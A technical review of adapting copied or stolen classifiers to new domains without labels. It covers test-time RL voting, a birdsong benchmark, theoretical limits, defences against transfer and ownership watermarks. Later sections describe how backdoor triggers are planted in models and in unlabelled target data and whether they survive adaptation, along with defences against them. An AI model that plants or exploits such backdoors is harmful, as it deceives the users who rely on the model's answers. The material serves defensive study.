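Later papers focus on this weakness. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote each round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting reduces dozens of answers to one and ignores how the rest were distributed, and that the majority may reflect a systematic bias. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) cites further work on failure and collapse but finds no formal account of when the votes are reliable.

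*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the majority for it is strong, and marking some answers as wrong. Requiring a stronger majority excludes close votes but does not correct a consistent mistake. In the two-option example, where each answer has a 40% chance of being right, all five answers agree only about 9% of the time, and they are wrong in 88% of those cases.

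The tool-verification paper instead uses evidence from outside the model, checking answers with a tool before they count towards the reward. In mathematics, a program can repeat the calculation, so this check can overturn a common wrong answer. The holder of a copied model may have no such tool for a question about a patient's scan or an unfamiliar area of law.

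## When adaptation fails, and why it is hard to detect without labels

Researchers developed most source-free methods on pictures of everyday objects. Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues tested them on birdsong in *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2023). They trained a classifier on correct labels, rather than copying another model. The training data came from Xeno-Canto, a public collection of about 675,000 recordings that each focus on a single bird and together cover 10,932 species. The classifier then had to identify birds in soundscapes, which capture everything within earshot of a microphone, including wind, rain and several birds at once.

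The soundscapes came from seven places. Boudiaf and colleagues used labels from one of them, High Sierras, to choose each method's settings, running about 200 experiments per method, and kept those settings for the other six. In each place, the methods adapted the model to 75% of the clips without using their labels, and the other 25% served as the test. The table gives mean average precision, where 100 is a perfect score. It is higher when the model ranks the species present in a clip above those that are absent.

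| Method | High Sierras | Sierra Nevada | Powdermill | Hawai'i | Caples | Sapsucker Woods | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.8 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 46.6 |
| New batch statistics | 53.0 | 47.0 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Tent | 53.5 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 43.7 | 20.2 | 45.7 |
| SHOT | 67.5 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 57.7 | 52.1 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| NRC | 66.1 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 37.8 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
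| Pseudo-labelling | 72.0 | 62.8 | 57.8 | 28.0 | 54.0 | 38.6 | 47.6 |
| DUST | 76.0 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 61.0 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Dropout student | 76.8 | 60.5 | 49.2 | 62.8 | 56.0 | 59.2 | 44.5 |
| NOTELA | 78.1 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 |

Pseudo-labelling here means training the model on its own most likely answers. DUST does this only for clips on which the model gives similar answers when dropout switches off different units. The dropout student learns to reproduce, with dropout on, the predictions it makes without dropout. Boudiaf and colleagues proposed NOTELA.

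Across the six test locations, the seven older methods scored below the unadapted model in 18 of 42 cases. A method's success in High Sierras was a poor guide to its results elsewhere. Pseudo-labelling, for example, gained 8.2 points there but lost 23.8 in Hawai'i. DUST improved the score in all six locations, but it did worse than no adaptation in five of them when each species counted equally.

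The dropout student could beat the unadapted model everywhere, but only with early stopping. Its scores rose, levelled off and then often fell. Finding the right moment to stop would have required labels. With the settings from High Sierras, its final scores were lower than the unadapted model's at Powdermill and in Colombia.

Tent made the model worse in all six places. Because a clip can contain any number of species, the model gives each species a separate probability of being present, and Tent can minimise entropy by pushing all of them to zero. Boudiaf and colleagues saw this kind of collapse. To test whether it explained the failures, they removed clips with more than one species and made the model choose exactly one. Tent then raised accuracy at Powdermill from 51.4% to 74.3%, but at Sapsucker Woods accuracy still fell from 33.5% to 5.4%. SHOT lowered accuracy in five of the six places.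 Its diversity term may be the cause, since it favours predicting all the model's species equally often, and each place has fewer than 100 species.

### How NOTELA uses neighbours

NOTELA adds information from the model's features to the dropout student, on the theory that features may still group similar clips together when the predictions have become unreliable. It works as follows:

1. With dropout off, calculate the model's probabilities p_i for each clip i.
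2. Find the clip's mutual neighbours, meaning clips that are on its list of nearest neighbours and have it on theirs.
3. Combine the two sources into a pseudo-label, y_i ∝ p_i^(1/α) × exp((λ/α) Σ_j w_ij p_j), and rescale it to add up to one. If the clip has d mutual neighbours, each gets a weight w_ij of 1/d, and all other clips get 0.
4. Turn dropout on, train the model to predict these labels, and repeat.

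The setting α controls how close the pseudo-labels are to 0% or 100%, and λ controls how much a clip's neighbours influence them. Suppose both settings are 1, the model gives a thrush a 40% chance of being in a clip, and the average for the clip's neighbours is 90%. The weight for "present" is 0.4 × e^0.9 ≈ 0.98, and the weight for "absent" is 0.6 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.66. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a pseudo-label of about 60% for the thrush.

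In High Sierras, removing the neighbours lowered NOTELA's score only from 78.1 to 77.0, but removing dropout lowered it to 61.3, below the unadapted model. The neighbours seem to matter more in unfamiliar places. Across the six test places, NOTELA averaged 61.6, against 55.4 for the dropout student and 51.2 for the unadapted model.

However, when each clip contained one species, NOTELA was the most accurate method in only three of the six places (the paper's text says four, but its table shows three). In Hawai'i its accuracy was 29.1%, compared with 56.1% for the dropout student. On VisDA, NOTELA reached 72.1% and SHOT 76.1%.

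Later evaluations outside birdsong also found that adaptation often lowered accuracy. Cygert and Sójka tested seven test-time methods on DomainNet-126 in 2024. Even with settings chosen using the test labels, six did worse than the unadapted model, which was 54.7% accurate. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tests on brain signals, SHOT lowered the average accuracy per class on ear recordings by 1.8 to 6.8 points for three models and left the fourth unchanged. Results on digitally damaged pictures are much better. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent gained an average of 28 points on noise and 15 on blur, though only 5 on weather effects. None of these studies started from a copied model.

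### Two hospitals with the same scans

Some failures come from a poor method or bad settings, but no method can avoid them all. Imagine two hospitals that have identical unlabelled scans and use the same model to label eyes healthy or diseased. The correct labels are the same for 80 of every 100 scans. The other 20 show faint spots, which are harmless marks at one hospital and early disease at the other.

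Any adaptation method receives the same model and the same scans from both hospitals, so it returns the same adapted model. If that model calls 14 of the 20 scans diseased, it makes 6 mistakes at the hospital where the spots are disease and 14 where they are harmless. For every such scan x, its answer h(x) is wrong at exactly one hospital, so its error rates on these scans satisfy

e_1(h) + e_2(h) = 1.

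The adapted model must therefore get at least half of these scans wrong at one of the two hospitals. The unadapted model's error rates also add up to one, so if adaptation reduces the error on these scans at one hospital, it raises the error at the other by the same amount. With more than two classes, the sum can exceed one because the model can give an answer that is wrong at both hospitals. A method that uses randomness returns each possible model with the same probability at both hospitals, so the argument applies to its average error.

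More unlabelled scans would not help, and neither would answers from the victim model or CLIP, because those answers depend only on the scan and would be the same for both hospitals. For the same reason, any score calculated without labels has the same value at both hospitals, so it cannot show at which one adaptation has helped.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved related limits in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* for methods that have labelled source data as well as unlabelled target data. The limits also hold for source-free methods, because these have less information to work with. The theorems concern three conditions: the labelling rule is the same in both domains, the inputs have similar distributions (a small divergence in the error bound), and some classifier in the chosen family does well on both domains (a small λ).

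An unchanged labelling rule is not enough if only one of the divergence and λ is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that, in this case, for any method and any amount of data, there is a task on which the method's error is at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%. If both are small, the error bound already gives a guarantee without requiring an unchanged rule, but measuring λ requires target labels.

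A classifier can fail on new data even when the rule linking inputs to labels hasn't changed. In a simplified version of an example from the survey, every old scan has an odd-numbered score and is healthy, and every new scan has an even-numbered score and is diseased. The rule that odd means healthy and even means diseased labels both sets correctly. But a classifier that can only apply a cut-off to the score will learn from the old scans to call everything healthy, so it will be wrong about every new scan.

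Ben David and colleagues also showed that a sensible adaptation method can help on one task and harm on another, even when both have the same training data. *Reweighting* gives more influence to source examples that resemble the target. Suppose the source scans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those scoring from 0.7 to 0.9 are healthy while all others are diseased. A classifier must choose one cut-off and call every scan below it diseased. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the scans scoring above 0.9. If all target scans score above 0.9, reweighting moves the cut-off to 1, so the classifier calls every target scan diseased. This cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the target scans are diseased, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are healthy.

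### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A method can rule out one of the two hospitals only by assuming something about the labels. The cluster assumption is that similar scans have the same label. But the method must still use the model's predictions to decide which label each cluster gets, and a weak model can swap the labels between clusters.

An unchanged labelling rule helps if the source data covered the kinds of input that appear in the target and the model learned the rule for them. A stolen copy can fail to meet these conditions even before adaptation, because the web photographs used to make it may reveal very little about how the victim labels retinal scans.

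Known class proportions can also help identify which class each cluster represents. If a hospital's scans form two pure clusters of 90 and 10 scans, and the hospital knows that 10% of its patients have the disease, then the smaller cluster must be the diseased one. If the clusters contain 50 scans each, knowing that half of the patients have the disease does not help identify the diseased cluster.

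Theoretical guarantees may still require unrealistic amounts of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied tasks where even very strong assumptions leave this problem. In one case that the survey describes, all target inputs have the same label, and the method only has to find out which. Yet no method can reliably do so if the number of labelled source inputs plus unlabelled target inputs is below

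√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. With a trillion possible inputs and both limits set at 10%, the method would need at least 775,000 examples. One labelled target input would give the answer immediately. In other settings, Ben-David and Urner proved that unlabelled target data can replace most of the labelled source data.

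### Choosing settings without labels

Researchers often choose a method's settings, such as the size of each update, by checking which score best on labelled target data. This makes results look better than a user without labels could expect, and it favours methods with more settings because researchers can try more combinations to find a good score.

Cygert and Sójka measured the effect on five datasets. They ran most methods with 8 or 16 combinations of settings and compared several ways of choosing a combination. These included entropy, consistency (whether predictions stay the same when the image changes slightly) and neighbourhood density (whether inputs with similar predictions sit close together in the features). The table shows some of their results as accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C contain damaged images, and AdaContrast trains the model to treat altered versions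 of an image alike.

| Basis for the choice | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | Tent, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C | AdaContrast, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 5.32 | 1.52 | 1.96 | 33.29 |
| Highest consistency | 59.56 | 29.79 | 23.39 | 3.90 |
| Highest density | 40.78 | 27.97 | 19.34 | 31.79 |
| Accuracy on source data | 59.93 | 27.98 | 28.87 | 33.29 |
| Accuracy on another benchmark | 59.56 | 31.08 | 14.60 | 31.81 |
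| 100 target labels | 59.17 | 30.29 | 32.25 | 31.81 |
| All target labels | 60.16 | 31.37 | 35.98 | 33.29 |
| No adaptation | 53.55 | 17.97 | 17.97 | 17.97 |

Choosing settings by entropy failed badly for Tent and EATA because both methods minimise entropy, and a collapsed model has very low entropy. Choosing by consistency failed for AdaContrast for a similar reason. Cygert and Sójka therefore suggest choosing by a measure that the method does not optimise. This usually gave accuracy within a few points of the best settings, but it failed on longer streams. When they repeated ImageNet-R, a set of artistic pictures, ten times, choosing AdaContrast's settings by density gave an accuracy of only 7.43%.

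How the settings were chosen also changed which methods looked best. With all the target labels, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth, but Tent did better than EATA under four of the five ways of choosing settings without labels. MEMO, which adapts to each image separately and then restores the original weights, was the most robust method. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed between 22.55% and 25.01% however the settings were chosen, but it was about ten times slower than the others.

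The birdsong study shows a similar gap on VisDA. Boudiaf and colleagues chose NRC's settings using corrupted ImageNet images, and the method reached 69.1%, compared with 85.9% in its original paper. The settings may explain only part of the difference, because they also tested on held-out images and measured overall accuracy instead of the average over classes.

Choosing settings with source labels avoids some of these problems, but *SKADA-Bench* (2024), a comparison of domain adaptation methods on several kinds of data, warns that it generally leads to worse settings for the target. *Perch 2.0* (2025), a later bird-sound model, instead used soundscapes for validation because they differ from the focused recordings used for training. This works for developers who have labelled examples of the kind of data they expect.

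### What confidence and agreement can estimate

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, answers it gives 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, but the two can differ in a new domain. Adaptation with Tent can widen the difference, because Tent raises confidence whether or not the answers are correct. Low entropy, which means high confidence, may still help identify a model's more reliable predictions, but it is poor evidence that an adapted model is better than the original.

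Disagreement between two models gives firmer information. Each time they disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of scans, their average error is at least 15%. Agreement does not give an upper limit, because both models can make the same mistakes. Even the convenient assumption that their mistakes are independent leaves an ambiguity. With two classes and the same error rate e for both models, the disagreement rate is

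D = 2e(1 − e).

A disagreement rate of 32% is then consistent with an error rate of either 20% or 80%. Choosing the lower figure means assuming the models are right more than half the time.

The holder can also compare the adapted model's answers with the original's. If adaptation changed 6% of the answers, accuracy on that data cannot have risen or fallen by more than six percentage points. Counting how often the adapted model gives each answer can reveal a collapse onto one or a few answers, although one answer should also dominate in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

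Several of these checks are weaker for a copy. Cygert and Sójka found that accuracy on source data was the only check without target labels that clearly separated working settings from collapsed ones. A thief who kept the queries can run a version of this check, but the labels are the victim's answers, so it measures how often the copy agrees with the victim on web photographs. A change that helped the copy grade retinas might lower that score. Someone who later obtains the copy without the queries cannot run the check.

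The copy's confidence is also hard to interpret, because the copy learned it from web photographs, and calibrating it would need labelled scans. Comparing several copies of the same victim would miss any mistakes they all inherited from it. A public collection of graded retinal photographs would be a better check than the old queries, at least for detecting a collapse.

### What a few labels are worth

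If a doctor labels n randomly chosen scans and the model's accuracy is p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.16/100), or about 8 points. This is enough to notice that accuracy has fallen to 20%, as it might after a collapse to one of five equally common grades, but not to confirm the one-point improvements that separate many recent methods. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so reducing it to half a point would take about 25,000 labels.

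Comparing the original and adapted models directly can take far fewer labels. Scans that get the same answer from both models cannot affect the difference in accuracy, so the doctor only has to label scans whose answer changed. If adaptation changed 4% of the answers, labeling a random sample of 250 of those scans would measure the gain or loss in accuracy to within about half a percentage point. This sample would not show how accurate either model is overall.

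A hundred labels can also help choose settings. In most of Cygert and Sójka's tests, they were enough to find a setting within one point of the best, although for EATA on ImageNet-C the gap was 3.7 points. The holder should not reuse the same labels to report the chosen setting's accuracy, because picking the highest score tends to exaggerate it. If 16 settings were all 80% accurate and their measurement errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about seven points better than it was. Testing all 16 on the same scans makes their errors more alike and the exaggeration smaller, but a separate set of labels avoids it.

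Checking a model's performance on rare grades takes more labels. If 2% of eyes have severe disease, 100 random scans will include about two of them, too few to tell whether adaptation has made the model miss severe cases. Finding 100 severe cases by random sampling would mean labelling about 5,000 scans. Labelling only the scans that the model grades as severe would take less work, but it would leave out the diseased eyes that the model grades as healthy.

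## Models built to resist adaptation, and hidden behaviour that survives it

An owner can deliberately train a model to work on the owner's kind of data and fail on other kinds, which is called *non-transferable learning*. For example, a company that sells a retina classifier for one brand of camera might want it to be useless to a thief whose scans come from another brand.

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, treat most such methods as versions of one objective:

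L = (mean loss on authorised data) − λ × (mean loss on other data).

Minimising L makes the model accurate on authorised data and, because of the minus sign, inaccurate on the rest. The weight λ sets the balance between these two aims. The subtracted loss has no upper limit, which can make training unstable. If the loss is −log of the probability given to the correct grade, it is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 9.2 when it is 0.01%. Training can therefore keep lowering L by making the model more confident in its wrong answers, even if it gets worse on authorised data.

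Some methods cap the subtracted loss. Others replace it with ordinary training on useless labels, such as equal probabilities for every class or each correct label moved up by one. A model trained on the moved labels would still group the scans by grade and only name the groups wrongly, so a doctor could in principle undo the protection by labelling one scan from each group.

These methods act on the model's outputs. Others act on its features, moving the features of unauthorised data away from those of authorised data so that the final layer can no longer classify the unauthorised data correctly. If the owner doesn't know what data a thief will use, they can blur, sharpen or recolour the authorised images, or train a generator to vary them, and treat the results as unauthorised data.

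Protecting a model can make it less accurate on authorised data. On Office-Home, an unprotected model was 66.4% accurate on authorised data and 36.9% accurate on the target data. The original method, NTL, reduced target accuracy only to 32.4%. A later method, CUPI-Domain, reduced it to 2.3%, but accuracy on the authorised data fell to 11.6%.

### Protecting a model after its data are gone

An owner who has deleted the training data cannot calculate the loss on authorised data. *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) is designed for this case. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a *mask* that specifies which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Peng, Qu and colleagues assume that some weights matter mainly for particular domains, so removing them should do little harm elsewhere.

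If the owner has unlabelled examples of the other data, the method works as follows:

1. Train a generator to produce images that the original model classifies confidently. These stand in for the authorised data.
2. Train a second generator to reproduce earlier stand-ins, so that the mask does not lose what it has learned from them.
3. Give the other data pseudo-labels from the original model. If the model is unsure about an image, average its predictions over several altered versions.
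4. Adjust the mask so that the masked model agrees with the original on the stand-ins and disagrees with the pseudo-labels on the other data. The reward for disagreement has an upper limit.

This method uses the tools of source-free adaptation to make a model resist adaptation. If the owner also lacks the other data, another generator changes the style of the stand-ins, and the method uses the results as the other data.

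Peng and colleagues tested the method on four digit datasets. For each dataset, they protected a model trained on it against use on the other three. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Real data available to the owner | Authorised data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised and other data | +0.3 | −51.6 |
| Other data only | −8.7 | −22.7 |
| Neither | −5.4 | −16.1 |

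(The paper reports a drop of 24.0 points for the other data in the middle row, but its individual results average 22.7.) Without the authorised data, the protection fell by more than half. Earlier methods did much worse with the same synthetic stand-ins. NTL lost 66.5 points on the authorised data, and CUTI-domain, the predecessor of CUPI-Domain, lost 84.7.

The protection failed in some cases that the averages don't show. With only the unauthorised data available, masking a model trained on digits with coloured backgrounds reduced its accuracy on plain handwritten digits only from 97.6% to 93.3%. With no real data, protecting a model trained on house numbers reduced accuracy by 15.2 points on the authorised data but only 9.7 on the unauthorised data. According to Hong and colleagues, the *MAP* paper did not test whether the protection survives further training.

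### Unlabelled adaptation against five defences

Hong and colleagues examined that question for five other defences in a benchmark called NTLBench. The defences were NTL, CUTI-domain, CUPI-Domain, H-NTL and SOPHON. H-NTL trains the model to base its predictions for other data on style instead of content. SOPHON simulates a thief's fine-tuning during training and is meant to keep the model inaccurate after real fine-tuning.

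The authorised and target data came from CIFAR and STL, two collections of small images with ten classes each. Hong and colleagues gave six source-free methods the protected weights and 10% of the training images, without labels for the target data. PLUE, like SHOT, trains on corrected pseudo-labels. CoWA is another source-free method, and DIFO adds guidance from CLIP. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the target data, then on the authorised data.

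| Adaptation | NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | SOPHON | CUPI-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 / 83.9 | 10.7 / 85.1 | 9.9 / 87.2 | 24.8 / 69.5 | 11.3 / 85.5 |
| SHOT | 29.6 / 63.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 | 41.9 / 86.6 | 56.7 / 64.8 | 11.3 / 85.8 |
| CoWA | 12.4 / 81.1 | 12.7 / 84.0 | 10.1 / 87.2 | 26.1 / 69.2 | 11.3 / 85.7 |
| NRC | 19.8 / 57.7 | 35.5 / 39.4 | 12.1 / 87.3 | 55.6 / 66.6 | 12.2 / 86.0 |
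| PLUE | 52.8 / 71.5 | 63.8 / 76.1 | 20.1 / 85.5 | 41.1 / 75.5 | 43.6 / 82.4 |
| AdaContrast | 9.8 / 9.4 | 10.0 / 9.3 | 12.1 / 86.3 | 33.4 / 64.5 | 11.3 / 47.2 |
| DIFO | 9.2 / 9.2 | 9.2 / 9.2 | 42.1 / 85.0 | 51.3 / 56.3 | 10.4 / 48.4 |

For every defence, at least one method recovered a large part of the lost accuracy, with best results from 42.1% to 63.8%. PLUE almost completely undid CUTI-domain, reaching 63.8%, compared with the 65.7% an unprotected model scored on the target data before any adaptation. Recovery is possible even when accuracy starts near 10%, the level of random guessing, presumably because the features still partly separate the classes after the outputs have become useless.

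However, a thief could not rely on such results. Target accuracy rose by more than ten points in only 13 of the 30 combinations, and choosing the best method for each defence would require labels. PLUE averaged 44.3% across the five defences and SHOT 34.8%. Only PLUE had much effect on CUPI-Domain. With NTL and CUTI-domain, AdaContrast and DIFO reduced accuracy to about 9% even on the authorised data, which suggests that the model collapsed. CLIP alone would probably do much better on such everyday pictures, so using the stolen model probably made DIFO's results worse.

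The comparison with 65.7% also understates what the defences achieve, because a thief could adapt an unprotected model too and might make it more accurate. But all these results come from one pair of image datasets and a network without batch normalisation, so they do not show whether replacing stored statistics would help a thief. Attackers who have some of the authorised data can also undo much of the protection.

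Target labels did not always help. The best of four basic methods for fine-tuning on labelled target images reached only 37.8% against NTL and 15.9% against CUTI-domain, far below what PLUE reached without labels. Fine-tuning might have done better with different settings, so a defence that withstands simple fine-tuning may still be weak.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Say No to Freeloader*, designed CUPI-Domain with thieves in mind who use domain adaptation to make a stolen model work elsewhere. It is not clear that newer defences resist unlabelled adaptation any better, and some address a different problem. *Patronus* (2025), for example, protects text-to-image generators against people who hold the weights, and describes existing defences against fine-tuning as focused on simple classification.

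### Whether a copy inherits the protection

Every attack in NTLBench started from the protected weights. A copy trained on the victim model's outputs might not inherit the protection, depending on the queries used to collect them.

Suppose the retina classifier works only on scans from the owner's brand of camera. If the protection also makes the victim give useless answers on web photographs, a thief who queries it with such photographs will get a poor copy, so the protection also defends against copying. If the thief instead queries it with retinal scans like the authorised ones, the answers will be good, and the copy won't learn from them to fail on other cameras. That copy might transfer about as well as a copy of an unprotected model. Scans from the new hospital would be the worst queries, because the copy would learn the victim's deliberately wrong answers.

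Whether real copies behave like this is an open question. Someone who later receives a copy also could not tell from its poor accuracy whether the cause was a defence, bad queries or an ordinary change of domain.

### Backdoors that survive adaptation

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Someone can plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and labelling them all with the chosen answer. The model works normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

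In *SSDA* (2023), Ahmed, Al Arafat and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive adaptation to clean data. They planted three kinds of backdoor in models trained on photographs from Office-Home, then used SHOT to adapt the models to artistic pictures. The adapted models were about 74% accurate on clean pictures, but gave the attacker's answer on 98% to 99.9% of pictures with the trigger. Other methods did not reliably remove a backdoor either. The table gives clean accuracy, then the attack's success rate, in per cent.

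| Method | Artistic pictures → clip art | Clip art → artistic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 55.6 / 74.2 | 67.4 / 96.3 |
| NRC | 56.9 / 60.7 | 67.9 / 83.9 |
| AaD | 58.4 / 79.0 | 66.5 / 67.7 |
| SSDA | 55.6 / 1.6 | 67.3 / 3.1 |

SSDA is their safeguard. It looks for *channels*, the groups of weights that each compute one feature, that can amplify their input unusually strongly, since backdoors tend to depend on these. If σ is the most that a channel can amplify its input, the method sets the channel's weights to zero when

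σ > (average σ in the layer) + γ × (spread of σ in the layer),

with γ set to 1. This also damages the model's normal abilities. SSDA therefore adapts an undamaged version with SHOT, uses its pseudo-labels to retrain the reduced model, and penalises large weights so that the backdoor does not return.

The safeguard barely reduces accuracy, but it can double training time and sometimes fails. On two Office-31 tasks, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image still succeeded more than 55% of the time. The user would not know, because measuring the success rate requires the trigger.

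*AdaptGuard* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) discards the suspect weights instead. It takes a separate network pretrained on ImageNet, trains it to reproduce the suspect model's answers on the target images, and then adapts it. It also trains this network on images slightly altered to be hard for it, so that small patterns have less influence.

Distilling a model into a fresh network is close to copying it, so these results give indirect evidence about whether copies inherit backdoors. In one Office-31 task, the trigger was a cartoon faintly blended into each picture. After ordinary SHOT, the model classified 4.1% of pictures with the trigger correctly. Distilling it into a fresh network before SHOT, using no pictures with the trigger, raised this to 56.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 90.8% to 88.7%. Part of the remaining gap between 56.7% and 88.7% may come from the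 cartoon making the pictures harder to recognise. The backdoor was also weaker after distillation in the two other tasks tested this way. A copy trained on queries without the trigger would probably lose much of a backdoor too, although some of it might remain.

An adapted model can be vulnerable to attack even if nobody planted a backdoor. Anyone with the original weights and suitable images can calculate a single faint pattern that, when added to images, makes the original model misclassify many of them. On Office-Home, such a pattern lowered the accuracy of models adapted with SHOT from 71.9% to 44.9%. With AdaptGuard, accuracy under the same attack was 67.8%. The owner of a stolen model still has the original weights, so they could use them to prepare this kind of attack on the thief's adapted model.

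### Poisoned target data

Unlabelled target data can introduce a backdoor into a clean model. In *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024), Sheng, Liang and colleagues added a trigger only to target images of one class. Adaptation gives most of these images the same pseudo-label, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that class.

With the cartoon trigger on Office-Home, the attack succeeded 80.8% of the time after adaptation with SHOT and 86.9% after adaptation with NRC. Only about 2.5% of the data was poisoned, and SHOT's accuracy on clean images fell only from 70.4% to 70.2%. The attacker did not need access to the model, so the same data could presumably affect an adapted copy, though the experiments used ordinary models.

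The safeguard DiffAdapt adapts the model once and then adds random noise to each target image. Poisoned images contain both the object and the trigger, so the model's predictions should change less for them than for clean images. DiffAdapt averages the changes for each predicted class and adapts the original model again, giving less weight to classes with small average changes.

DiffAdapt reduced the attack's success after SHOT from 75.8% to 2.6% when the trigger was calculated to resemble the chosen class, but only from 80.8% to 69.6% when the trigger was the cartoon. The method doubles the computation and lowered accuracy by about two points. It may also treat classes unfairly. If one grade of retinopathy is naturally easy to recognise despite noise, DiffAdapt would give scans of that grade less weight even if nobody had tampered with them.

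Sheng and colleagues note that methods that make only small changes to a model while it is in use may be harder to poison, but they did not test this.

### Knowledge of classes missing from the new data

A model can also keep abilities that its new holder does not need or should not have. In *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't*, Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a satellite-image model that can recognise airports. Adapting it to images of another country may still teach it to find airports there, even if none of those images show one.

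The experiments removed three classes from the target data, adapted models to the rest, and tested them on the missing classes. With a recent source-free method, accuracy on these classes was 58.1% on Office-Home, 90.1% on Office-31 and 38.7% on DomainNet-126. With SHOT, it was 24.7%, 68.0% and 39.6%. A model that had never learned the classes scored zero. A chest X-ray model moved from one public collection to another still recognised 16.0% of cases from the class it was supposed to forget.

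This matters to an owner who deleted training data for privacy reasons, because the adapted model may still contain what it learned from that data. Devalapally and colleagues propose removing the unwanted classes during adaptation. Their method generates images that the model confidently assigns to an unwanted class, sets that class's probability to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. If the probabilities are 0.8 for the unwanted class and 0.15 and 0.05 for two others, the new label is 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The model trains on these labels while it adapts to the real target images, and the method updates the generated images as the model changes.

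Accuracy on the unwanted classes fell to zero on all three object benchmarks, and accuracy on the remaining classes dropped by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Blocking a label would also reduce accuracy to zero without removing the model's knowledge of the class, so Devalapally and colleagues tested whether an attacker could distinguish the forgotten classes from ones the model had never seen.

The method also relies on the model to generate suitable images. In a copy made with web photographs, an image that strongly represents "severe retinopathy" might look nothing like a retina, and training on it might not remove the copy's knowledge of real scans.

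### Proving ownership after adaptation

An owner who suspects theft can look for a *watermark* or a *fingerprint*. In *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe a watermark as something the owner adds to a model, either in its weights or in its answers to special inputs. A fingerprint uses distinctive answers the model already gives, so the owner does not have to change the model. They say protection should ideally still work after, for example, a customer fine-tunes a skin disease model to recognise pneumonia.

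Many watermarks are backdoors that the owner planted. The results of Ahmed and colleagues therefore suggest that such a watermark in stolen weights could survive adaptation with SHOT, NRC or AaD, but that SSDA could erase it. A clinic that used SSDA for safety might destroy the evidence of theft without knowing that the model was stolen.

*DeepTracer* treats a model as stolen if it gives the owner's chosen answer on more than 20% of the watermark inputs. All the backdoors that survived in the table far exceeded this rate, and SSDA reduced their rates to well below it. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the threshold came from tests of DeepTracer's own watermark. Collapse could also cause a false positive, because a model that gives the owner's chosen answer to nearly every input would exceed the threshold even without a watermark. The owner should therefore also check the model's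 answers to ordinary images.

A watermark must survive copying before it can survive adaptation of the copy. According to *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024), watermarks in practice do not withstand attacks that copy a model's behaviour. Its method simulates many possible copies and selects trigger inputs that should work on all of them. These inputs also worked on stolen copies that differed from the simulated ones. Adaptation could still change a copy's answers to these inputs, and the evidence on backdoors has little bearing on triggers selected this way. Wang and colleagues found that the watermark in CUPI-Domain withstood common removal methods, but these did not include unlabelled adaptation.

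Fingerprints have a similar gap. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) defines a robust fingerprint as one that still works after changes that preserve the model's performance. *LiteGuard* (2026) likewise considers thieves who disguise a model without making it worse. But adaptation is meant to change a model's answers, and it can reduce performance on the original data. In NTLBench, SHOT lowered the CUTI-domain model's accuracy on authorised data from 85.1% to 35.3%. A fingerprint could meet the first paper's definition and still fail to identify a stolen model that had changed that much.
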